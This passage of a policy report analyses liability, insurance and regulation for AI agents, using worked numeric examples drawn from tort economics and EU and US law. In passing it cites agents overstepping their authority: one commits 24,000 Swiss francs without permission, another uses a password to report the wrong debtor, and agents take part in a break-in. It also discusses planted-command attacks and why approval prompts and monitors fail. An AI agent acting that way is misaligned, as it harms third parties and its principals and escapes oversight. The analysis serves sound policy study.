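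Bertolini and Riccaboni's argument depends partly on how people behave when someone else pays. If human takeovers prevent $10 of harm a month and cause $4 when people step in wrongly, an owner who pays for accidents will keep the controls that allow them. If the manufacturer pays instead and users become careless, wrong takeovers might cause $12 of harm, and the manufacturer will remove the controls. It would have a reason to keep them if users stayed careful. Bertolini and Riccaboni suggest that fines, criminal penalties or prices based on recorded behaviour could discourage carelessness. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure which cars companies built under different rules.

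The party that is liable on paper may also not be the one that pays. Bertolini and Riccaboni express the user's expected share of the cost as

E(R_P + R_I) + R_U

R_U, R_P and R_I are the shares of responsibility that belong to the user, the producer and the infrastructure, such as road sensors. E measures how far the legal system departs from these shares when it assigns costs, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the user pays for everything). If the shares are 30%, 50% and 20%, the user should pay 30% of the costs, but with E at 0.6 she pays 72%.

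They expect much of the cost to stay with the user or owner, because suing a manufacturer is expensive and the manufacturer understands the data far better. The same is likely true of agents. To recover its losses from the developer, a dental practice would have to explain why the agent used a password, probably using the developer's own records.

The table extends the argument to agents.

| Who pays | Cars | Software agents |
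|---|---|---|
| The owner or deployer | A switch between human and automated driving | Approval prompts, pause buttons, activity logs and limits that the business can set |
| The manufacturer or developer | No human controls | Automated checks, blocked actions, remote shutdown and fewer settings that customers can loosen |

The comparison is imperfect. A passenger only has to give a car a destination, but a business often has to explain what it wants as the work develops, so the developer of a general-purpose agent can't remove the user altogether. A liable developer could instead stop the agent from contacting credit bureaus at all. That would protect Ms Lopez but could block useful work whose benefits the developer can't charge for. And drivers usually have to buy insurance, while the deployer of an agent may have no insurer pressing it to choose a safer agent.

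Claude Code fits the theory only loosely. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for what the agent does, and users can still interrupt it or return to manual approval, much like the driver of a car with a switch. But users' wish for fewer interruptions explains the move to auto mode better than the contract terms do.

### Human approval as a legal shield

Asking a person to approve an action can protect the developer even if it doesn't prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people take the blame when automated systems they had little control over fail. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the system is protected at the expense of the nearest person.

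Germany's 2017 law on automated driving shows how this can happen. As Bertolini and Riccaboni describe it, the driver may look away from the road but must be ready to take over when the car signals or the need is obvious. A driver who reacts too late may be at fault, even though people are bad at staying alert when a machine does the work. Bertolini and Riccaboni add that a court could instead find the car defective for giving the driver too little warning.

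An agent developer faces the same temptation. Suppose an agent would do $100 of harm a month without checks. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, an approval prompt would reduce that harm to $86 and an automated classifier would reduce it to $11.

If the user's click means that the developer pays only 10% of the remaining $86 in harm, the developer owes $8.60 in damages with the prompt. With a classifier, the developer can't point to a user's click and might have to pay for the whole $11 of remaining harm. It would then choose the prompt, even though that lets through almost eight times as much harm. The prompt is cheaper for the developer only if it expects to pay less than about 13% of the harm that users approve.

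If the receptionist approves the report on the wrong Ms Lopez, the practice that employs her will generally be liable for any negligence on her part. Liability would therefore move from the developer to the practice, though the receptionist might still lose her job.

Courts may not treat a user's click to approve an action as much of a defence. Herbosch argues that users should be more accountable the better able they are to make an informed decision. A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate can reasonably share the blame for relying on it, but a receptionist who sees only "Submit report?" cannot know that the agent has found the wrong person.

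Evidence of approval fatigue weakens the defence further, because a product's maker can be liable for foreseeable misuse. A developer that knows about approval fatigue should expect some users to approve actions without reading them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told senators in September that agents' speed and volume of activity often make detailed human supervision impossible.

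Developers can also make human review a condition of using the agent. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), effective November 12, clarified its rules for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, a person must have the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations in these uses. For some physical actions, a qualified person must watch and be able to intervene.

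Such a rule can prevent serious mistakes if the reviewer has enough time and information. It could also help protect the developer from liability if something goes wrong, because the developer can argue that a business that skipped the review broke the policy. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) warns that businesses that build on Claude may also be exposed to risk from their own users' behaviour.

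### Control that creates a duty to use it

Keeping control can instead expose the developer to more liability. American employers generally pay for harm that employees negligently cause at work, because employers have the right to control how employees do their work. A company usually doesn't have to pay for the negligence of an independent contractor, who decides how to do the job.

Yao uses these rules as an analogy for agents. In one example, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He had authorised it to seek access, but not to spend that much. Yao proposes using the log to find where an agent left its assigned task, much as courts ask whether an employee had left their work to pursue business of their own.

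The law doesn't treat a program as an employee, so the analogy doesn't make the developer an employer. The right to control matters more between companies. Courts have sometimes held a franchisor responsible for a franchisee's conduct when the franchisor controlled the relevant part of the franchisee's business. A developer that dictated how the dental practice collected its debts might face a similar argument.

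American law also has a retained-control rule, familiar from construction accidents, under which a company that hires a contractor but keeps control over part of the work must use that control with reasonable care. By analogy, if the developer monitors agents for stolen passwords and can stop them remotely, the neighbouring clinic could argue that the developer should have stopped this one. The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would go further and base liability on practical control, according to Forkast.

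The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Member states have to write it into national law by that date. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company and have to wait for the national law.

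Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they released the product. Under the Directive, they lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause was within their control. Manufacturers have control if they can supply updates, even if they don't.

Suppose a family buys an agent in January 2027. In June, criminals find a way to make it delete files by sending it an email. The developer could fix the problem in a day but waits until September, and in August the agent deletes the family's photographs. The developer can't escape liability by showing that the agent was safe in January. The developer would have a much stronger defence if it had supplied the fix in June and the family had failed to install it.

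The Directive would do little for Ms Lopez or the clinic. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover a more expensive mortgage, and only individuals can claim, so the clinic couldn't recover the cost of its investigation. A developer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to victims under the Directive, but this only helps people whose losses the Directive covers.

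### Whether the law rewards giving up control

A developer might respond to these duties by giving up the control that creates them. Suppose an agent would do $100 of harm a month without remote monitoring. Monitoring costs $10 and reduces the harm to $40, so society's total cost falls from $100 to $50.

If the developer doesn't monitor, victims can rarely prove that it was at fault, and it pays 10% of the harm, or $10. If it does monitor, its own records help victims show what it missed, and it pays half of the remaining harm, or $20, plus $10 for monitoring. The total is $30, so the developer is better off not monitoring. It would monitor only if it expected to pay more than 30% of the harm when it didn't.

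These numbers are invented, and existing law partly removes the reward. A court can find a developer negligent for failing to monitor, or find an agent defective for lacking a remote stop. Under the European rule, the ability to supply updates is enough, so a developer gains nothing by leaving that ability unused.

A developer that releases a model's weights, by contrast, loses the power to repair other people's copies. It can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for that product, and a commercial developer remains liable for defects already present when it released the weights.

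Under the AI LEAD Act, courts would consider whether a product was already defective when the developer sold or distributed it. Releasing the weights would therefore not excuse a developer whose agent was already dangerous. But the bill has no rule like Europe's for missing safety updates, so it would put less pressure on developers to repair agents after release.

Liability alone is unlikely to determine whether a developer keeps control of its models. A developer that releases its weights loses some of the income and influence that come from running the model itself, and one that stops monitoring may miss attacks on its own systems. The incentive to give up control is probably strongest for a small developer that earns little from remote control and whose victims would struggle to prove their case.

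The 2026 break-ins may make that strategy riskier. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have given early warning of the Hugging Face attack. The next victim of an unmonitored agent could cite that estimate as evidence that a careful developer would have monitored the agent.

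## Liability rules that could close the gap

Under current American law, a developer usually pays for its agent's mistakes only if a victim can show that the developer was careless or the product was defective. The main alternative is strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm its agent causes even if the developer was careful. Both rules can lead a developer to take the same precautions, but they differ in how much risky work they encourage and in what happens when courts make mistakes or victims don't sue.

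### Care and activity

Shavell (1980) set out the basic difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose each report that the debt-collection agent sends to a credit bureau does $6 of harm on average, and checking the debtor's date of birth costs $2 and cuts the harm to $1. For simplicity, suppose also that the developer and the dental practice are a single business. That business makes the check under either rule because doing so saves it money. Under strict liability, it pays $3 per report with the check and $6 without it. Under negligence, it pays $2 with the check, because a careful business owes no damages, and $6 without it.

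Strict liability and negligence lead a business to send different numbers of reports. Suppose the first 1,000 reports a month are worth $10 each to the business, the next 1,000 are worth $5 each and a third 1,000 are worth $2.50 each. Every report costs society $3 even with the check, so the business should not send the third 1,000. A strictly liable business pays the full $3 per report and stops at 2,000. Under negligence it pays only $2 per report, so it sends all 3,000, and society loses $500 a month.

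In Shavell's terms, the number of reports is the activity level. Courts applying a negligence rule seldom consider it. For example, they ask whether a driver was careful, but rarely whether the trip was worth taking. The rule does give victims a reason to limit their exposure, since they bear the harm that careful injurers cause. A pedestrian can respond by choosing a safer route, but Ms Lopez can do little to avoid other people's agents.

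### Where correctability falls

Some aspects of correctability are matters of care that a court can judge, such as whether an agent has a stop button or an approval step. How much work the agent does on its own is closer to an activity level. A developer can supply every customary safeguard and still encourage customers to let the agent take a million actions a day, each with a small chance of hurting someone.

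Courts can't check several things besides activity. *Liability for Robots* (2021), a draft by Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi, gives the examples of a driver's glances in the mirror and a manufacturer's spending on safety research. Courts can't check much of an agent's trained disposition either. Strict liability leaves decisions about training and research to the developer, which knows more about the costs than courts do and pays for the harm that remains.

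A negligence rule works better than strict liability when few victims sue. In the illustrative model, oversight costs 50c² and the potential harm is 60, so the socially optimal c is 0.6. If we ignore demand and reputation, a developer that expects to pay only a third of the damages it owes chooses 0.2 under strict liability. Under a negligence rule that requires 0.6, it can spend 18 on oversight and owe nothing, or fall short and pay at least 18 in oversight and damages combined. It therefore meets the standard whenever it expects to pay more than a third of the damages, because meeting the standard removes its whole liability, while extra oversight under strict liability only reduces it gradually.

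That reward becomes a problem if the court sets the standard too high. A developer that expects to pay in full for falling short will meet a standard of 0.9, because meeting it costs 40.5 and falling short would cost at least 42. Under strict liability, the developer would have chosen 0.6. A court would also have to judge how many harmful actions the checks stop, because if it only counted approval prompts, a developer could meet the standard with prompts that nobody reads.

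The case for negligence is strongest for controls whose effect and cost a court can measure, such as requiring confirmation before an agent deletes a database. Strict liability is better for training, research and how much autonomy agents have overall, provided enough victims can bring claims.

### How far to automate

A liability rule can produce the right precautions and still lead to too much or too little automation. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) models a monopolist selling robots that can run themselves in some conditions and need a human driver in others. Before selling any, the manufacturer invests in widening the conditions in which they can run themselves, which raises *a*, the probability that a robot can do so. Of all published models, this one is the closest to a developer's choice of how much human control to design out.

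In autonomous mode, every user gets a benefit of 1, and the manufacturer maintains the robot and is liable for accidents. When a human drives, the user gets a benefit of *v*, which varies between 0 and 1 across users, and the user takes the precautions and is liable for accidents. The victims are third parties. Langlais and Li assume that precautions cost less in autonomous mode, so accidents cost society less in that mode.

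The law can apply strict liability or negligence to the users, and either rule to the manufacturer. All four combinations lead both sides to take efficient care, for the reasons Shavell gave. The investment goes wrong because the manufacturer weighs different gains from society. Society should raise *a* until the cost of a further small increase equals

*Q* × [(1 − *v*) + (*H* − *M*)]

Here *Q* is the number of robots in use, *v* is the average value among their users, and *H* and *M* are the costs of accidents, including precautions, in the human-driven and autonomous modes. The monopolist follows the same formula with different numbers in it:

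- **Its *Q* is the number it can profitably sell.** A monopoly price makes this too low. A negligence rule pulls the other way, because the price then leaves out the harm that careful users and manufacturers cause.
- **Its *v* belongs to the buyer closest to walking away.** The monopolist's single price depends on that buyer, who gets the least from driving and so gains the most from automation. This makes investment look more valuable than it is for the average buyer.
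- **Its *H* and *M* include only the costs that users and the manufacturer bear.** If users are strictly liable and the manufacturer is liable only for negligence, automation turns harm that someone pays for into harm that nobody pays for. If the rules are the other way round, automation moves costs onto the manufacturer and looks worse than it is.

The table applies these formulas to invented numbers. Users' values of *v* are spread evenly from 0 to 1. When a human drives, efficient precautions cost 0.1 and leave expected harm of 0.6. In the autonomous mode, they cost 0.05 and leave expected harm of 0.25. The investment costs 1.11*a*².

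| Rule for users | Rule for manufacturer | Potential users who buy | Chance the robot can run itself | Welfare, as share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | | 38% | 10% | 100% |
| Strict liability | Strict liability | 17% | 4% | 70% |
| Negligence | Strict liability | 47% | 6% | 83% |
| Strict liability | Negligence | 19% | 7% | 74% |
| Negligence | Negligence | 52% | 14% | 87% |

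Strict liability on both sides ranks last, even though it is the only combination that makes someone pay for all the harm, because the monopolist already charges too much and strict liability raises the price further. Negligence on both sides comes closest to the best result, but still leads to too many robots and too much automation. Other numbers would change the ranking, and Langlais and Li find no combination that is best in general. The investment can be too high or too low under each of the four.

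They identify a package that would produce the right investment. A regulator sets the number of robots at the social optimum, the manufacturer charges each buyer exactly what the robot is worth to that buyer, and both sides face strict liability. The individual prices make the manufacturer count every buyer's gain, not just the last buyer's, and strict liability makes it count all the harm, so its profit rises and falls with society's gain. If the manufacturer faced only negligence liability, it would invest too much even with the rest of the package in place. The package would be hard to implement because the regulator would have to know the right number of robots, and the manufacturer would have to know what each customer would pay and be able to keep all the customers' gains.

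*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) is more favourable to strict liability. In its model, fully autonomous cars compete with ordinary ones. A careful driver owes nothing under negligence, so switching to an autonomous car saves her only the effort of driving carefully. Under strict liability, switching also frees her from paying for accidents, so more people switch and the manufacturer has more reason to invest in safety. Strict liability for both drivers and the manufacturer therefore produces a better result than negligence for both, although not the ideal one. The paper disagrees with Langlais and Li partly because it allows for only two types of driver, so the manufacturer sells either to one type or to everyone. Langlais and Li let sales vary continuously.

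Both models assume that automation can make accidents cheaper to prevent. That is reasonable for cars, but a debt-collection agent may be most dangerous when nobody is watching it. In that case, giving it more autonomy would increase the harm, and a rule that encouraged this could make outsiders worse off.

### Making the manufacturer pay for what is left

Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2022), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a rule they call manufacturer residual liability, which combines negligence for operators and victims with strict liability for the manufacturer. A negligent operator or victim pays for the accident. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

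| | Operator careful | Operator negligent |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim careful** | Manufacturer pays | Operator pays |
| **Victim negligent** | Victim bears the loss | Operator, victim or both, depending on the version of the rule |

Suppose the agent reports the wrong Maria Lopez. The practice pays if the receptionist approved the report even though the screen showed two different dates of birth, and the developer pays if the practice did everything it reasonably could. Ms Lopez would no longer have to prove that the developer could have designed the agent better, which is one of her main obstacles under product liability.

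Under this rule, the operator and the victim take care to avoid paying. The manufacturer then expects to pay for every accident that remains, so it spends on safety research until another dollar of research would prevent only a dollar of harm. In the 2021 draft, expected harm is inversely proportional to research spending. If research spending of *r* leaves harm of 10,000/*r*, a manufacturer that pays for all of the harm spends 100 and leaves harm of 100. If it expected to pay for only a quarter, it would spend 50 and leave harm of 200. Buyers don't need to know which robots are safe, because a dangerous robot costs its manufacturer more in damages, which raises its price.

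A careful operator pays nothing for accidents, so it may again use the agent too much. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer charge for each use. In the credit-report example, a fee of $1 per report would raise the business's cost from $2 to $3, and it would stop at 2,000 reports. Many developers already meter their customers' use, so the fee would be easy to collect. Tsoy's finding that a provider may pass liability on in its fees does not weaken this proposal, because the fee makes customers take the harm into account.

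The 2021 draft predicts that manufacturers would respond to the rule with free updates, leases instead of sales, and expiry dates, because each old robot still in use exposes them to claims. An agent developer would likewise have a strong reason to keep the power to update or retire its agents. This power would help outsiders when an agent turned out to be faulty, but it would also give the developer more power over customers who can't easily leave.

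The draft's weak point is its test for whether the operator was careful. The developer avoids liability whenever a court finds the operator negligent, so it could again use approval prompts to protect itself legally. The draft also assumes that a human can direct and override the robot, so it doesn't cover machines that run without such a person.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

None of these rules deters a developer from risking a disaster whose damages it could never pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm and the same conduct could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. These damages would be proportional to the risk of catastrophe, so the developer would pay for that risk when smaller accidents occur.

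Suppose a flaw gives an agent a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. The same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a break-in that costs its victim $5 million. If the developer only has to compensate the victim of the break-in, it expects to pay $500,000. To make the developer bear the larger risk too, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages after a break-in, because a 10% chance of paying $1 billion is an expected cost of $100 million.

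A $20 million fix that halved both risks would save the developer only $250,000 in compensation. With the punitive damages, it would save about $50 million, so the developer would pay for it.

The result depends on the court recalculating the award for each developer. If the award were fixed at $1 billion, a developer would gain from spending almost $50 million on a filter that halves the chance of a break-in but does nothing about the catastrophe, although the filter would save society only $250,000. An emergency shutdown that halved only the chance of catastrophe would save society $50 million, but the developer would gain nothing from it. The award gives the right incentive if the court raises it to $2 billion for a developer that adds the filter and lowers it to $500 million for one that adds the shutdown.

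That requires a court to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the award could be $10 billion or $100 million. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has held that few awards more than nine times the compensation are likely to be constitutional, and the award in this example is 200 times the compensation. A legislature could relax the conduct requirement but not the constitutional limit.

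The proposal also works only if a suitable smaller accident happens first, and some catastrophes might come with no warning. A developer facing a $1 billion award would have a strong reason to hide the accident that triggered it. A company with $50 million in assets can't pay $1 billion. Such a company would still refuse the $20 million fix, because the fix would save it at most $2.5 million.

### Compulsory insurance

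A law could require developers to carry insurance for harm they could not pay for themselves. In an earlier example, a developer with $50 million had no reason to spend $4 million a year on monitoring that would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. If it had to insure the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be $10 million without monitoring and $2 million with it. The developer would then buy the monitoring and save $4 million a year overall.

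This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer monitors its agents. If it can't, the premium is the same either way. The developer then has even less reason to take care than before, because the insurance also protects its own $50 million. Economists call this moral hazard.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the answer.) Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careful ones less, refuse cover to those without basic safeguards and pay for safety research. His evidence from other industries is mixed.

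| Industry | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Insurers inspect plants and charge riskier ones more. Premiums analysed in 1981 implied a serious accident every 400 reactor-years, against an official estimate of 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events favoured the insurers. |
| Cars | Insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Drivers who let insurers monitor them became about 30% safer. |
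| Pollution | Insurance appears to reduce disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. For small, frequent pollution it has little benefit and sometimes makes things worse. |
| Cyberattacks | Insurers have set premiums well overall, but some supplied lawyers who helped customers bury damaging information. |
| Terrorism | Before September 11, 2001, insurers typically included terrorism at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of cover at one Chicago airport rose more than 275-fold. |

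Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have recognised, even with little data, but fail badly on dangers they haven't thought of. They do most to prevent losses when a few large customers face rare, severe accidents that harm outsiders. Specialised insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, do best.

Trout also favours strict liability, because a negligence rule gives insurers more scope to cut their payments by helping customers defeat claims rather than by preventing harm. An insurer that covered a whole industry might even discourage better safety practices, since courts often judge care by what the industry normally does.

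Trout therefore recommends a narrow insurance requirement for frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models. Each would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They could not use a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would do little to challenge the parent's judgment. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much beyond $500 million. Lawmakers could therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers didn't.

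Trout bases this proposal more on the race for customers, safety research that benefits rivals and founders' overconfidence than on developers' inability to pay claims. He thinks the largest technology companies could survive a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that private insurance could cover. In 2025 he doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI could easily meet such a claim, but Anthropic's reported valuation has since risen from about $60 billion to over $900 billion.

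The proposal would leave out most small companies that build agents on other firms' models, although inability to pay is a more serious problem among them. Trout argues that a broad requirement with low limits would prevent little harm, because insurers don't find it worthwhile to inspect many small customers. Such a requirement could still get Ms Lopez compensated. That might be reason enough to require insurance of a developer of debt-collection agents, much as most American states require it of drivers.

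Insurers would probably affect some kinds of control more than others. Trout accepts that they may be unable to judge whether one company's model is riskier than another's. But they can see how many customers an agent has and what work it does, so premiums could at least discourage excessive activity. To encourage care, insurers would rely on conditions they can verify, such as activity logs or a working stop button, which are the same visible controls that negligence law already rewards.

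An insurer could also demand too much control, because it pays for an agent's mistakes but doesn't benefit from the agent's useful work. If it offers a discount for extra checks, the developer can compare the saving with the cost, but if the only approved insurer requires those checks, the developer has to add them or stop operating. This danger would be smaller if the developers owned the insurer, though they might then set its requirements too low.

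### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power shows how compulsory insurance can work for a new and dangerous technology. Utilities were at first largely unwilling to build reactors because they couldn't buy affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, directed liability to the plants' operators and committed the government to covering losses beyond the insured amount. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers, which employs its own nuclear engineers. Since 1975, reactor operators have also had to contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's insurance, which gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety.

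Directing liability to one party would solve some of the problems victims of AI agents face. Ms Lopez would not have to work out whether the developer, the practice or the supplier of the underlying model was to blame. Insurers could also offer more cover to one company than to several that might all face claims over the same accident. However, the other parties would lose their reason to be careful. This matters less for a nuclear plant, where the operator controls most of what happens, than for a dental practice's AI agent, because the practice decides what the agent may do and which records it can open. Trout would direct liability to developers only for a narrow set of catastrophes, where this objection is weaker.

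The Act also limits the industry's total liability. If an AI law capped a developer's liability at $10 billion, the developer would bear only 10% of the harm from a $100 billion disaster. Trout argues that a high enough cap does little damage, because beyond some point a larger potential loss no longer changes how much companies and insurers spend on safety. If that is wrong, the cap amounts to a subsidy for the most dangerous agents. The government could charge for the risk above the cap, as Trout suggests it do for disasters too large for private insurers. Unlike punitive damages, this charge would not require a smaller accident first.

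Private cover is limited even for nuclear power. After adjusting for inflation, American Nuclear Insurers offers little more cover than the industry's insurers did in 1957. AI agents would be harder to insure than reactors, which stay in one place and change slowly, because a developer can update an agent overnight and customers can run thousands of copies.

### When full liability goes too far

Making a developer pay for all the harm its agent causes can push control above the social optimum if the developer can't charge for all the good the agent does. De Chiara and colleagues cite Galasso and Luo's 2018 study of medical implants, which found that greater liability risk sharply reduced innovation by implant makers but not by their suppliers. This shows that liability can discourage new products, but not whether society was better off without them.

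Lawmakers could offset the developer's preference for too much correctability by making it liable for less than the full harm. In the illustrative model, a developer that was fully liable but did not capture all the benefits chose a correctability of 0.8, when the optimum was 0.6. Cutting its liability for harm to third parties to 62.5% would bring its choice back to 0.6. If the developer also feared a large loss of reputation, liability would have to fall to 25%. Both percentages depend on the model's invented numbers.

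Lower damages would leave Ms Lopez to bear the rest of her loss, but a public fund could cover it. Alternatively, the government could keep liability at 100% and subsidise the useful work that the developer can't charge for, such as correcting patients' bills. The subsidy would have to depend on the agent doing that work, since a general payment to the developer would not change how often the agent stopped to ask.

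A negligence rule offers protection without a fund or a subsidy. In both of those cases, a developer liable to third parties for falling below a required level of 0.6 would choose exactly 0.6, because going further would cost more than it saved. The court must know that 0.6 is the right level and be able to tell whether the developer reached it, but it doesn't need to know how much of the benefit the developer captures or how much a scandal would cost the developer.

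## Regulation that sets or tests the level of control directly

A regulator can decide how much control is required before an agent hurts anyone, or test the agent before customers get it, whereas a court decides how much control was reasonable only after the harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that the choice between the two approaches depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and how much each system costs to run.

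### When rules work better than lawsuits

Liability leaves the choice of controls to the developer, which makes sense if the developer knows more than a regulator. A developer usually knows more about its own agent, including what an extra check would cost and how often customers would ignore it. But a regulator that collects reports from every developer may know more about failures that recur across the industry, such as the mistake in a contractor's test environment that affected both Anthropic and Meta.

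Developers' limited ability to pay and the low chance of a lawsuit both favour regulation for many agents. A start-up ignores harm it could never pay for, and even a rich developer is unlikely to be sued by people like Ms Lopez, who may never learn that an agent was involved. Before an agent hurts anyone, a regulator can fine its developer for leaving out a required check. The fine can be small enough for a start-up to pay, and nobody has to trace a victim's loss back to the agent.

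Liability costs less to run than regulation, because courts spend money only when someone sues, while a regulator has to inspect careful developers too. Suppose inspecting 1,000 developers costs $50 million a year and lawsuits over their agents would cost $10 million. Inspection is then worthwhile only if its benefits, minus the cost of any extra checks, exceed those of the lawsuits by at least $40 million.

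Shavell concluded that regulation and liability should usually be used together. In the illustrative model, suppose a small developer's agent could do 30 of harm, so its socially optimal correctability is 0.3. The developer has no assets, so under liability it chooses 0. A large developer's agent could do 90 of harm, so its optimum is 0.9. The large developer expects to pay for 80% of the harm, so it chooses 0.72. The regulator can't tell the two agents apart and has to set one minimum for both.

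| Policy | Small developer's c | Large developer's c | Combined welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | 0 | 0.72 | 6.1 |
| Minimum of 0.6, no liability | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| Minimum of 0.6 and liability | 0.6 | 0.72 | 6.1 |
| Minimum of 0.3 and liability | 0.3 | 0.72 | 1.6 |

Without liability, the best single minimum level of control is 0.6. With liability, the regulator does better with a minimum of 0.3, because the large developer already has a reason to supply more control. A minimum does not stop a developer from supplying too much control.

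### Duties to let people oversee and stop an agent

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known rule on correctability, requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override its decisions. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The original text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

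This duty does not apply yet. The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start applying on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into products such as medical devices, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry association. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows that the amended law still requires designs that allow human oversight.

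Many agents will fall outside the high-risk list. Its stand-alone uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that decides who gets a loan would probably count as high-risk, but one that collects a dentist's bills might not, even though its mistakes can prevent someone from getting a loan.

To enforce Article 14 well, a regulator has to know how people behave with a product, which is much harder to establish than whether it has a stop button. An agent with an approval prompt, a warning about automation bias and a stop control would pass a checklist inspection even if its users approved nearly everything. The developer also has to work out what "safe state" means for each kind of task and plan a safe stopping point. For example, if someone stops an agent halfway through moving patient records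 between two systems, some records may be in neither.

An American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals only with shutting AI systems down. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

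The bill is narrow. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, that a company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model might therefore be exempt in its first year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but it would probably not have covered that incident, because the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

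A shutdown switch also achieves little if nobody knows when to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in early July, but its staff did not understand what the agents were doing. Requiring developers to monitor their agents would have been more useful for that kind of failure than requiring a switch.

### Certificates for levels of autonomy

A regulator could instead limit how much an agent does without its user. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest of their five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to make a case that the agent, with its particular model and tools, is safe at that level in a given setting. The debt-collection agent might get a certificate for level 5 for sending reminders, but only for level 4, at which a person approves its actions, for writing to credit bureaus.

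Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes assigning liability for harm according to its own five levels of autonomy. Users would bear most of the liability up to level 3, and developers would bear more of it at levels 4 and 5. The brief also discusses whether level 5 agents should need official authorisation in some high-risk settings. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already requires authorisation for self-driving cars.

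Feng and colleagues' scale is based on the user's role, while Interface's also covers how broad the agent's tasks are and how much of the outside world it can reach. A simple program that sorts files all night without supervision is at level 5 on the first scale but would probably rank lower on the second. Interface accepts that nobody yet has a good test of autonomy, because autonomy depends on the agent's tools, its interface and how people supervise it, as well as on the model. A certificate could also become outdated as soon as the developer updates the model or the customer changes a setting.

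Interface expects that stricter rules for level 5 would lead developers to prefer level 3 or 4 agents with clear control points, such as approval for payments. That would help if people used those control points well. But suppose an agent with an automated check counts as level 5 and needs an authorisation costing $500,000, while the same agent with approval prompts counts as level 4 and needs none. A developer could save the money by replacing the check with prompts. If the check and the prompts performed as they did in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the level 4 agent would let through about eight times as many dangerous actions as the level 5 agent.

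The brief also warns of moral hazard among users, who might deploy level 5 agents carelessly if they never had to pay for harm. Interface therefore wants users to keep a duty to choose and supervise agents sensibly, whatever the agent's level.

### Trial release followed by approval

Certificates and oversight duties both require the regulator to judge an agent's risks before anyone has much experience of it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines what a regulator should do when nobody knows the risks and the developer is more optimistic than everyone else. In the paper's model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone at once, or first to a limited group to learn how much harm it does. The system can come off the market afterwards.

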